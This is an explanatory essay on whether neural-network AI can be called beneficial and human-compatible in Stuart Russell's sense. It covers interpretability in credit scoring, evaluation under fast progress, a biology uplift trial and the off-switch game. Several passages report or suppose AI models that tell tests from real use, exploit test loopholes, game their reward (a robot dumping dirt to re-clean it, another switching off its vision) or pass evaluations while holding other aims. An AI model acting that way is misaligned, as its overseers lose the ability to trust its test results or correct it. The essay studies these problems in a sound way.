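# Whether sub-symbolic AI systems can be judged beneficial and human-compatible

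## What "sub-symbolic", "beneficial" and "human-compatible" mean

Sub-symbolic AI is AI whose behaviour comes from a large set of learned numbers, none of which a person can interpret on its own. Neural networks are the main example today, and they include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The older kind, symbolic AI, works from explicit rules and symbols that a person can read, as a tax calculator does. Engineers build a sub-symbolic system by statistical learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward.

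The computer scientist Stuart Russell supplied the terms "beneficial" and "human-compatible". He calls a machine beneficial to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve their objectives. A machine is human-compatible if its designers built it to serve human preferences but left it uncertain what those preferences are, so that it asks people what they want, defers to them and accepts correction. It is not obvious how to apply either term to a sub-symbolic system, which consists of numbers that people cannot interpret, and a loan decision illustrates the difficulty.

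### A loan decision, by rule and by network

A bank that turns down an applicant because of a credit score needs to explain which parts of the record counted against them, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out. With written rules this is easy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) prints a complete scorecard for predicting default. A loan gets 5 points if the total interest received is high and 5 if the total payment is low. It gets 2 if the last payment was small and 2 if that payment was long ago. High income, a recent issue date and a low outstanding principal add 1 point each. At 11 points out of 17, the card flags the loan. (These are facts about loans already running; a card for new applicants would have different lines.)

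Anyone can redo the sum and, more usefully, dispute the card's rules. Oddly, the card counts high income as a sign of default. A loan with both of the five-point marks and nothing else has 10 points and passes, but if the same borrower had a high salary, the card would flag the loan. A loan officer who notices this can ask whether the income line is an accident of the data and strike it out, and the next reader will see exactly what changed.

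The researchers, not a banker, produced this card by fitting an equation to data and then simplifying it into a rule. So the line between symbolic and sub-symbolic should depend on whether a system's parts mean anything to a reader, not on whether the system was written by hand or learned from data.

A neural network can take the same seven facts as seven numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers, adds an offset to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, using its own weights. Each layer thus computes f(Ax + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, A the grid of weights, b the offsets and f the fixed function. The last layer outputs one number, the estimated chance of default. During training, a program calculates which direction of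 change in each weight would reduce the error on past loans, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.

A reader can check all of the network's arithmetic, its error rate on loans that the bank kept out of training, and how the score changes when income rises and everything else stays the same. But the network has no separate rule about income that a reader could delete. The first layer combines income with the other inputs, and its effect can depend on the rest of the record. When the bank retrains the network on next year's loans, every weight may change, and nobody can tell how the lending policy has changed by comparing the two sets of weights.

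Lenders accept this because learned models often predict better. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, where methods that combine many small models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. Some of the most popular methods since then add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. A person can read one branch of one tree, but the full set has no table of coefficients that a lender could give a regulator.

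*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes a common way to produce reasons after a model has made a decision, in which a second, simpler model approximates the first for cases similar to one applicant's, and the bank takes its reasons from the simpler model. According to work reviewed in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, those reasons can shift materially when the data or the sampling changes slightly, which is a problem for a letter meant to tell someone why they were refused a loan. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) accordingly distinguishes interpretable models from those that are only explainable. Logistic regression, for instance, is interpretable because it transforms an applicant's age, income and debts by a formula that people can write down and follow.

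### Where the distinction comes from

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988) named the "subsymbolic paradigm". Connectionists modelled the mind as a network of simple units that pass numbers to one another, whereas traditional models used symbols with roughly the meanings of words. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a pattern of activity over many units corresponds to a word, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. A single unit therefore stands for something finer than a concept. For example, one network of the time learned English past tenses and represented "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

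Smolensky argued that a network is still sub-symbolic when an ordinary computer simulates it with a program full of symbols, because those symbols stand for the activity of units and the strengths of connections. They do not stand for concepts such as income or risk, so reading the program does not help anyone find those concepts.

He also listed the advantages of written rules, such as the laws of a nation or the rules of an organisation. Many people have access to them, different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows, and a novice can apply them. A bank's scorecard has all of these advantages to a greater degree than the network does.

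Smolensky's central hypothesis would limit how precisely the words "beneficial" and "human-compatible" can describe a sub-symbolic system. He proposed that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally workable only at the level of its units, and that a description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate. "Beneficial" is an everyday concept. If he was right, it can at best be part of a well-supported summary of a network's conduct, not an exact description of its mechanism. However, he was writing about human intuition, and said that he was formulating the hypothesis, not arguing for it. The hypothesis is a reason to expect this difficulty with today's language models, but it doesn't prove that the difficulty exists.

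André Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, defines the distinction without referring to psychology. In symbolic AI, the building blocks have meanings that together determine the meaning of the whole. A sub-symbolic system has an effect as a whole even though its building blocks lack individual meaning. Platzer illustrates symbolic AI with an inference: if it rains, the road is wet; the road is not wet; so it is not raining. Each part of the inference means something, and a proof justifies the conclusion. Little can be said about a single weight from the middle of a network, and the largest language models had up to a trillion weights when Platzer wrote.

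In his example of what can go wrong, someone trains a network to recognise rain in photographs, but all the rainy pictures were taken at night and all the dry ones by day. The network may sort every training picture correctly by detecting night instead of rain. Testing it on pictures held back from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the rainy ones were also taken at night.

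Platzer does not think that symbols are simply better. Somebody has to write down everything that a symbolic system needs to know, and the world is uncooperative: birds fly, Tweety is a bird, and Tweety turns out to be a penguin. Nor can logic look at a road and see whether it is wet, a job that he would give to a network. (He wants to combine the two approaches, an idea that returns with the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI.)

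### How developers make a language model

A language model starts as a network whose weights are random numbers. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training program feeds the network a stretch of this text, and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. After a vast number of these steps, the network predicts text very well, which requires it to have learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount about how people reason.

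At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then turn it into an assistant or an agent through post-training. They train it further on sample conversations, on answers that people rated above other answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that has to pass a test.

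Objectives enter this process through the penalty for bad predictions and the later ratings and rewards. These are all part of the training program, which developers leave behind when training ends, keeping only the weights. The finished model is a file of numbers and a recipe for multiplying them, and no line in it states a goal. Developers usually put readable written instructions before each conversation, but what the model does with them also depends on the weights.

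So people have to infer a model's goals, if it has any. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, explains that good training results are not enough to establish those goals, because two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. A rain detector and a night detector would be such a pair.

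### Russell's definitions

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of building machines, in which people define an objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. This model is older than language models and covers symbolic systems too. A route planner looks for the shortest path to a destination, and a reinforcement learner looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward. On this view, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can achieve *its* objectives, and making it more intelligent always looks like progress.

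King Midas had this problem. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too. In an article for Science Focus, *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener also saw that this had not mattered much while machines were stupid, because people could reset them and try again. In an essay for Time, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, Russell traces concern about AI to this old problem combined with rapid progress.

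Russell's favourite modern example is social media, where algorithms choose what to show users so as to maximise clicks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he describes how an algorithm can do this by learning what people like, as one would expect, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks people with extreme views are easier to predict. He is not consistent about how much damage this has done. The book blames it for a resurgence of fascism, while his later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The definition depends on the mechanism, in which a machine meets an objective that sounded fine, but does so in a way nobody wanted.

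Russell's repair is to change one word. Machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives. Since our objectives are in us and not in the machine, he adds three principles for designers, which the chapter gives in full and which come to this:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
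3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Uncertainty about its goal gives a machine a reason to ask people what they want and to let them switch it off, as Russell and his colleagues showed for a simplified game. Without that uncertainty, it has no reason to listen to anyone. "Human-compatible" is a convenient name for a machine built this way. The term is also part of the name of a research centre in Berkeley, which Russell set up with a grant of over $5.5 million, according to the Future of Life Institute.

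"Our objectives" covers some eight billion people, whose objectives can conflict. In the Science Focus article, a robot called Robbie tells its tired and hungry owner that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves her to make her own dinner. Robbie may well be beneficial to humanity, but nobody would buy such a robot. Preferences also change, and a machine might change them to make them easier to satisfy, which is the same problem as with social media.

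Language model training mostly follows the standard model, since it adjusts the weights to score highly on a measure that developers fixed beforehand. RLHF partly follows the third principle, because ratings are a kind of human behaviour. But for Russell, the main difference between the standard model and the new one is the flow of information about preferences while the machine is running. A chatbot sometimes asks what the user meant. It may do so because something in it represents uncertainty about the user's wishes, or because raters liked that sort of reply, and a transcript would look the same in either case.

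### Aligned and safe

A system can easily fit one of the descriptions "beneficial", "human-compatible", "aligned" and "safe" but not another, though writers often use the last two in place of the first two.

A system can be beneficial without being human-compatible. A spam filter, for example, has a fixed objective and doesn't learn what people want, but it can still serve its users well. Russell allows for such cases, since he treats the standard model as an acceptable special case of his own when people can state the objective completely and correctly. A system can also be human-compatible without being beneficial. A chess tutor built on his three principles would defer to every instruction, but it would be of no benefit if it inferred from a pupil's blunder that the pupil wanted to lose. Russell uses the blunder to show that a machine needs some idea of how people make mistakes.

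A system is aligned if what it actually pursues fits what people want, and safe if it is unlikely to do serious harm in a stated use. A medical assistant that pursues only the patient's recovery but misreads the dose is aligned but unsafe. A system can also be very safe without being useful, as when a loan program passes every application on to a human officer.

Researchers use "value alignment" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, surveyed 172 papers and analysed 85 in full. They found that the papers broadly agreed on the general idea, but some didn't define it, and the definitions others gave were diverse and often shallow. Their search ended in November 2023, so it predates most of the systems in use now. But *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still finds no agreed meaning for the phrase, and notes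 that the literature often leaves "values" undefined.

The choice of definition can decide the verdict. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. On that definition, nobody could certify a finished model as aligned once and for all. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws on the economics of employers and employees, and treats a system as misaligned whenever its objectives are wrongly specified or it and the people it acts for have unequal information. Taken literally, that would make almost any network whose workings people cannot read misaligned from the start, however well it behaved. The plainer definition, a fit between what a system pursues and what people want, leaves open whether such a network is aligned.

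### Three readings of "can be classified"

Asking whether a sub-symbolic system can be classified as beneficial or human-compatible means asking at least three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A learned system could surely be "beneficial", because Russell's definition covers actions and objectives, not what the machine is made of. A network could even be beneficial by luck. "Human-compatible" is a stricter term because the design must include uncertainty about human preferences, which in a network has to come from training. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) thought it likely that the field would move back within a decade toward systems made of modular parts with well-defined meanings. The decade is not over, but the leading systems of 2026 are still very large networks.

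**Evidence.** The network trained on the night photographs might have learned to detect rain instead. Nobody can tell from those photographs, but testing it on a few pictures of a wet afternoon would help a lot. It is much less clear what the equivalent test would be for a language model that people use for everything from homework to running servers. *You Are What You Eat* concludes that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety for generally intelligent systems in wide use. Evidence also applies only to the weights that were tested, and the next model has different ones.

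The question of **authority** is who is entitled to judge a system beneficial and human-compatible. In lending this is partly settled, since a bank owes the applicant reasons and a regulator can ask to see the model. The developer of a language model usually judges its own product, in a report called a system card. In a 2022 essay, Russell asks how to ensure that only suitably designed systems reach the public. He expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, because one bad failure would hurt the whole industry, and he points to the software checks that phone applications already have to pass. He is more pessimistic about enforcement, given how badly the world has done at containing malware. Who pays for the judging also matters. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic who argues that under financial pressure alignment work often becomes "product development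 in disguise".

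## Why rapid progress makes the judgement harder

Developers replace the weights of their leading language models every few months. If studying a model takes longer than that, people will have to judge each one before anyone has finished studying it. Norbert Wiener worried about this in 1960, when a computer that could learn to play checkers was still new.

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can make a network more capable without understanding it any better.
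2. Good evidence about a model takes time to gather, and by then developers have usually released a better model.
3. A more capable model has more ways to pass a test without having the aim that the testers had in mind, and its mistakes can cost more.
4. Models eventually get nearly everything on a test right, and then the test can no longer tell a good model from a better one.

If all four are true, faster progress leaves people with weaker grounds for calling the next system beneficial or human-compatible. The system may still be both, but people know less about it when they start using it.

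### Capability without understanding

A developer who wants a better language model can run much the same training program on a bigger network, with more text and more computers, and see what comes out. This differs from building a longer bridge, where an engineer has to work out how it will carry the load. Developers can forecast fairly well how much scaling up will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do.

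Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) after a summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. The report states that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that people still poorly understand how models work internally. Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and neither technique requires anybody to know how the model reaches its answer.

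*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) reproduces a chart showing that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, every 5.7 months until around 2015, and roughly every 9.9 months after that. There is no comparable measure of how well people understand these systems, so nobody can say exactly how far understanding has fallen behind.

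An essay called *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* goes further and predicts that understanding will stay behind. Its author expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of coincidences and hacks. Researchers who untangle the mess will learn how to steer the model, but they will also see where it wastes effort, and the author guesses that the second kind of insight will come first and make models stronger. This is a guess, as the essay admits. One commenter found it odd to say that AI had become less scientific just when researchers finally had working systems to study. The first premise is well supported as a description of the present, and much less so as a forecast. (The audit of a model with a planted goal, later on, is a test of how much researchers can now find out.)

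### A trial with 153 novices

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but those tests did not measure whether the models would help an inexperienced person do the work by hand. Finding that out required studying novices in a laboratory.

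Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, participants worked four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks. They were given goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, and a list of supplies that included some useless ones.

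The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a detectable difference (P = 0.759).

Other results look better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped a little or even reduced the chance of success, but they probably did not triple it.

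The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, while a separate panel of experts and forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

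The paper is dated February 18, 2026, which is 180 days after the last session. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of what had happened to the models in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI compiles it by combining the results of many tests into one score, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Four models set new records between the end of the trial and the paper:

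| Date | Event | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 comes out and participants get access | 150.0 |
| August 22, 2025 | Trial ends | |
| October 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| February 18, 2026 | Date of the paper | |

The number of records depends a little on the method. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's table, with slightly different scores, gives six if every model that beat all earlier releases is counted, including two released on the same day. Some of the gains are also smaller than the measurement error. The 90% range for GPT-5 Pro is 148.9 to 152.5, so it may be no better than GPT-5. But the overall rise is clear enough, and since participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, most of the trial concerned weaker models.

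Four records in six months is about the usual rate. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model has held it for about seven weeks. The newer edition of the index shows a similar pace. Seven models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, took the lead and lost it after a median of 47 days. Claude Fable 5 lasted longer, taking the lead on June 9, 2026 with a score of 162.5 and still holding it in early September. Even so, if a team began an eight-week trial on the day a model took the lead, the model would typically lose it before the team had finished the trial and begun analysing the data.

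Some of the trial's findings will go out of date more slowly. The 6.6% success rate without models will still be a useful baseline for the next trial. It will also still be useful to know that models with excellent scores on written biology tests gave novices wrong DNA sequences, and that participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The reassuring result can't be carried over to newer systems. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, because newer systems make fewer mistakes like the wrong DNA sequences and people are getting better at using them.

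Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may impose rules that do no good, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. In August 2025, an official who wanted to restrict these models would have had to rely on written tests, which the trial later suggested were a poor guide. By the time the trial's results were available, the models it had tested were no longer the strongest. The same delay affects Bengio and colleagues' report, which covers evidence published before December 2025 but came out in February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro set its record between those dates.

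### More ways to pass a test

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants a clean floor but asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

A cheaper robot that cannot empty its own container would clean the floor. The owner's request was wrong from the start, but only the more capable robot could exploit the mistake, so the owner could have had years of good results with the cheaper one without discovering it.

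A test of whether a system has the intended aim can lose most of its value as systems become more capable, even if the results stay as good as before. As an invented example, suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to have the intended aim or some other aim, and a system with the intended aim always passes. If a system with another aim passes only one time in ten, a pass raises the tester's confidence that the system has the intended aim from 50% to about 91%, since 1 / (1 + 0.1) is about 0.91. If a system with another aim is capable enough to pass nine times in ten, a pass raises that confidence only to about 53%.

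According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for language models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Capable models don't necessarily have bad aims, but one that did could pass the tests just as one with good aims would, so testers can't tell the two apart as easily. The section on tests of behaviour discusses how much this weakens the evidence.

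Better models usually make fewer mistakes at any given job, but people give them bigger jobs. If a model makes half as many mistakes as its predecessor but its users trust it with ten times as much money, they should expect to lose five times as much. Bengio and colleagues add that agents, which act with little supervision, give people less chance to step in before a mistake does damage.

The last premise, that models become too good for existing tests to measure, is the easiest to confirm. By the time of the 2026 report, leading systems matched or beat experts on standard examinations in subjects from law to chemistry. Testers respond by writing harder examinations. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the group had begun tracking 13 more tests, after adding nine in June. The group had also helped create a test in which a model rebuilds a real program from scratch,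 sometimes over weeks. The best model scored 56%, which leaves plenty of room to measure further gains in capability.

Safety tests are harder to replace. Many of them have reassured people because the model could not explain how to make a weapon or break into a computer, so its aims hardly mattered. Once a model can do these things, a harder version of the test will not restore that reassurance. Developers then have to argue that the model wouldn't do harm, or that their safeguards would stop it, and it is much less clear how to make a harder test of whether a model's intentions are good.

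### How the argument developed

Wiener's 1960 article in Science already contained the first two premises. He wrote that people's understanding of their machines would have to keep pace with the machines' performance, and that human criticism of a fast machine might come too late to matter. A few years later the mathematician I. J. Good imagined the extreme case, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. As Burden recounts, Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones and leave human intelligence far behind.

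In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to design "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. He distrusted neural networks, and in 2008 he complained in blog posts that they attracted people who hoped to build intelligence without understanding it. In a book chapter that year he retold the story, probably a legend, of an army network that was meant to spot tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, the same fault as in Platzer's rain detector. Neural networks advanced much further than Yudkowsky expected, which made the lack of understanding a more serious problem than if they had failed.

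Russell began writing about "value alignment" in 2014, when he proposed in a comment for the website Edge that the field aim for intelligence provably aligned with human values. *Research Priorities* followed a conference in 2015, along with an open letter supporting it that more than 8,000 people signed. Russell and colleagues gave progress as the reason for their agenda. They argued that once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth large sums, which fund more research.

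They also explained why nobody can prove that a machine is beneficial. A proof would show that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the machine's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The machine can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against. Proof is even harder for machines that learn, because the known statistical guarantees mostly apply to simple settings and need impractically large samples even there.

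In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) criticise this way of stating the problem. They argue that AI safety researchers used tools from game theory to turn a social question, what people want from machines and who decides, into a technical one. In their view, the field looked closely at society mainly where human survival was at stake. If they are right, some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the speed of progress, and better engineering would not remove it.

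*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, connected the worry to the machine learning of the time. One example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it might switch off its own vision.

In the same year, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) asked in *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* whether neural networks still fit the way the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had imagined AI, as a strategist that maximises a goal its programmers wrote down. Alexander, who called his post uninformed speculation, pointed out that networks are good at learning categories from examples. A child learns what a bird is from a parent pointing at a sparrow and then a raven, without hearing a definition. Children learn "good" and "bad" in much the same way, so perhaps a network could too.

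Alexander knew the standard objection that a machine might notice that happiness is good and conclude that it should inject everybody with heroin. He replied that people don't draw this conclusion, though he wasn't sure why, and suggested that researchers find out. In the comments, a defender of MIRI quoted its view that designs people can align are a small target in a very large space, and that researchers are unlikely to hit it unless they understand how their systems reason.

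In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked large companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

### Models that already understand what people want

Alexander's guess has held up fairly well. A current language model will readily explain why it would be wrong to make everyone happy with heroin. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that this kind of ability makes human values easier to specify for a machine than earlier writers had expected. They had thought it extremely hard because the full list of values is long and any omission could be disastrous. But GPT-4 could already judge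 ordinary outcomes about as sensibly as most people, and anyone could read its judgements. Developers might use a similar model to score the plans of a more powerful system without having to write the list.

Yudkowsky and others associated with MIRI answered that they had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand people but pursue something else. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* similarly argues that convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that a model can predict what people would say or would like to hear, which it could do while pursuing other goals.

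Barnett argued that a hard part of the problem, getting human values into a usable form, had turned out easier than people expected, and he seems to be right about this. He did not claim that understanding human values was enough. Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the source of information about preferences, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has learned a great deal from that source. But training a model to predict text does not make satisfying those preferences its only objective, as Russell's first principle requires. Progress has made it easier to build a system that could be human-compatible, but it has helped people much less in judging whether they have built one.

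Using one model to score another also brings back the vacuum cleaner problem. The scores are useful as long as the model being scored earns them by making good plans. A more capable model may also find plans that score well without being good.

### Whether progress can supply its own safety tools

A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* raised a better objection than the one about science: people may be unable to learn to control advanced AI until they have something close to it. The commenter's example was the Wright brothers, who according to a popular story succeeded because they worked out how to steer before they added an engine. In the commenter's account, they spent much of their time making a better glider, and collected their own aerodynamic data when the published figures turned out to be wrong. They solved the control problem quickly once they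 had a capable glider.

Models can also do some of the safety work. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, responds to, a task too tedious for most human teams. Most of the explanations were poor, but more than 1,000 scored well on the researchers' own test. The larger hope is to build automated alignment researchers, models that propose safety experiments, run them and report the results, with thousands of copies working at once. If these models speed up safety research as much as they speed up other AI research, our understanding of AI systems might stop falling behind their capabilities.

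Two things limit how much automation can help. The first is timing. GPT-2 was already four years old when researchers used GPT-4 to explain its neurons, and the essay's author expects models to be useful for increasing capability long before they are useful for alignment. The second is that people have to check the work. That is fairly easy when an experiment ends in a number, such as how often a method finds a flaw that researchers planted. It is much harder to check a claim that the method will also find flaws nobody planted. If people ask a model to check that claim about its successor, they already have to trust the model. Automation will therefore probably help most with the kinds of evidence that people already know how to check.

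### Small steps and a disputed pace

Rapid progress can still be gradual. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, and The Decoder notes that when the lead changes, the jump in capability is now smaller. If each model is only slightly better than the last, people have some reason to think most of what they learned about the last one still applies. A fault may also show up in a mild form first, while it is easy to fix.

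*AI as a science* illustrates the weakness of this reply with the example of Bob, whom a country is considering as its dictator. The country first makes him mock dictator of his town, and he behaves well. But his neighbours there could still beat him up or refuse him the job. Once he commands the army, he has options he never had before, and his good conduct in the town is weak evidence of how he'll use them, even if he hasn't changed.

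The essay is about machines that could overpower the world, but the same thing happens on a small scale whenever a company gives a well-tested chatbot access to its servers. The chatbot's weights and index score are the same as the day before. A smooth curve on a capability index is therefore a reason to expect models' abilities to change gradually, but it doesn't guarantee that people will expand their access gradually.

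AI systems' test results have been improving faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, also began to grow faster in 2024. Some people doubt that progress is as fast as these results suggest, and Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which good results before release often overstate how useful a model is in practice. They found that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. They consider it plausible that progress will slow down, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically by 2030.

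The laboratory novices illustrate the gap. If six points on an index make little difference to their work, a trial of GPT-5 may be a fair guide to later models, and evidence goes out of date more slowly than the list of records suggests. Only repeating the trial would show whether this is true.

Slower progress would help with this, but only partly. Epoch AI measures a rise of 6 points a year for models that don't work through intermediate steps before they answer. At that rate, the rise over the 180 days between the last session and the paper would have been about 3 points instead of 7. Slower progress would not have stopped the owner of the vacuum cleaner from asking for the wrong thing.

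## The off-switch game: a machine that is unsure what people want

The vacuum cleaner owner's mistake would have mattered much less if the robot had treated her request as a clue to what she wanted and let her switch it off when it started emptying dirt onto the floor. In 2016 Stuart Russell and three colleagues worked out, for a very simple case, when a machine has a reason to do both.

### Assistance games

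*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each of a range of possible answers and revises these probabilities as it watches the human. Later papers call this an assistance game.

The reward at each step is R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the situation, h and r are what the human and the robot do, and θ stands for everything the human cares about. The game starts with a random draw of θ, which the human sees and the robot does not. At each step, both act, collect the reward and see what the other did. A fixed rule then gives the probability of each next situation. To play as well as possible, the robot needs to keep track of only the present situation and its current probabilities for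 θ.

In an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, machines watch people and infer what reward they are pursuing. The researchers saw two faults in it. First, a machine that adopted the reward it inferred would want the same things for itself. A household robot should learn that people want coffee in the morning without wanting coffee itself. The technique also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

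In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea of her tastes would conclude only that she prefers paperclips, guess that she values them at about 0.75, and make 90, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that recognises this as a signal will make 50 of each, worth 50. Because the two share a reward, both benefit when she teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program in either behaviour.

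### The game with one switch

Later that year the same four researchers published *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a much smaller assistance game about a single decision. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can tell the human its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Or it can switch itself off.

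Suppose a robot gardener must decide whether to cut down an old tree. It assigns a 60% probability to its owner finding the tree a nuisance, which would make cutting it down worth +10 to her, and a 40% probability to her loving the tree, which would make cutting it down worth −10. If the robot is off, nothing happens, which is worth 0. For now, we assume the owner is never wrong about what she wants.

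| Robot's choice | Tree is a nuisance (60%) | Tree is a favourite (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it down at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting because her refusal prevents a 40% chance of losing 10. The robot lets her reach the switch because the same reward counts for both of them, and she knows something about that reward that the robot does not. It does this without any built-in tendency to obey or any rule about switches.

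The example generalizes. Let U be the unknown value of the action. If the human never errs, waiting beats the robot's next best option by the smaller of two amounts: the expected good that waiting still allows (in the example, 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected harm that it prevents (0.4 × 10 = 4). Neither amount can be negative, and the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative, because both amounts are then above zero.

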